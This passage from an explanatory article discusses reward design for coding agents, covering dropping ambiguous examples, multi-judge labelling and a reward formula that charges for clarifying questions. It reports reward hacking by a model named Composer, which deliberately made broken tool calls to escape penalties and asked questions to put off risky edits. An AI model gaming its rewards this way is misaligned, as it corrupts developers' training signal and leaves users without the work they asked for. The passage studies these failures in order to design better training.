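It would be safer to delete only code that both the tests and a model's self-audit mark as unneeded. For doubtful code, the developers could keep the lines but exclude them from the loss, so that the model isn't trained either to write them or to leave them out. Deletion can also require replaying the run, because if the agent rereads the file later, the recorded output will still contain the deleted lines.

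### Leaving cases out and asking questions

Some cases are too ambiguous to label. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical and science questions with several judges. They left out the attempts on which the judges disagreed most and gave more weight to confident judges. This method beat training with any single judge, whereas averaging the judges' scores did not.

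For code, this would mean discarding a patch when the judges disagree over whether, say, a second backoff function is justified. But an agent can exploit the practice of discarding examples. Cursor used to discard examples in which Composer had called a tool incorrectly. Jackson and colleagues report that the model then learned to make broken calls on tasks where it expected to fail, because those calls never earned a negative reward. If disagreement always protects a patch from a penalty, training may produce more patches that divide the judges. Developers should therefore check how often they discard patches and have people label some of the discarded ones.

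The agent could also ask the user. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions too, but it did so to put off risky edits, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward.

One remedy is to reward only the finished change, and charge a little for each question:

```
reward = (1 if the final change is acceptable, otherwise 0) − 0.1 × number of questions
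```

The penalty of 0.1 for asking a question fits a case where answering it takes 2 minutes and reviewing a bad patch takes 20. Suppose the issue asks for retries "where appropriate", and the agent doesn't know whether retrying `upload` could submit an order twice. If it has a 60% chance of being right by guessing and a 95% chance after getting an answer, its expected reward is 0.85 for asking and 0.60 for guessing. If it is already 90% sure, guessing has the higher expected reward. A penalty of 0.01 would make asking better in both cases, and a penalty of 0.4 would make guessing better in both.

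During training, another model will usually answer the agent's questions. Jackson and colleagues warn that simulated users introduce errors. If the simulated user always knows the answer, the agent will learn to expect more from its questions than real maintainers can provide. The training tasks should therefore include users who don't know or don't reply, so that constant questions aren't always the best strategy. They should also include faults that need a larger fix, such as the same crash in `fetch` and `upload`, so that the agent doesn't learn to always make the smallest possible edit. The agent doesn't need to ask about the new timeout, because it can complete the retry without touching it.
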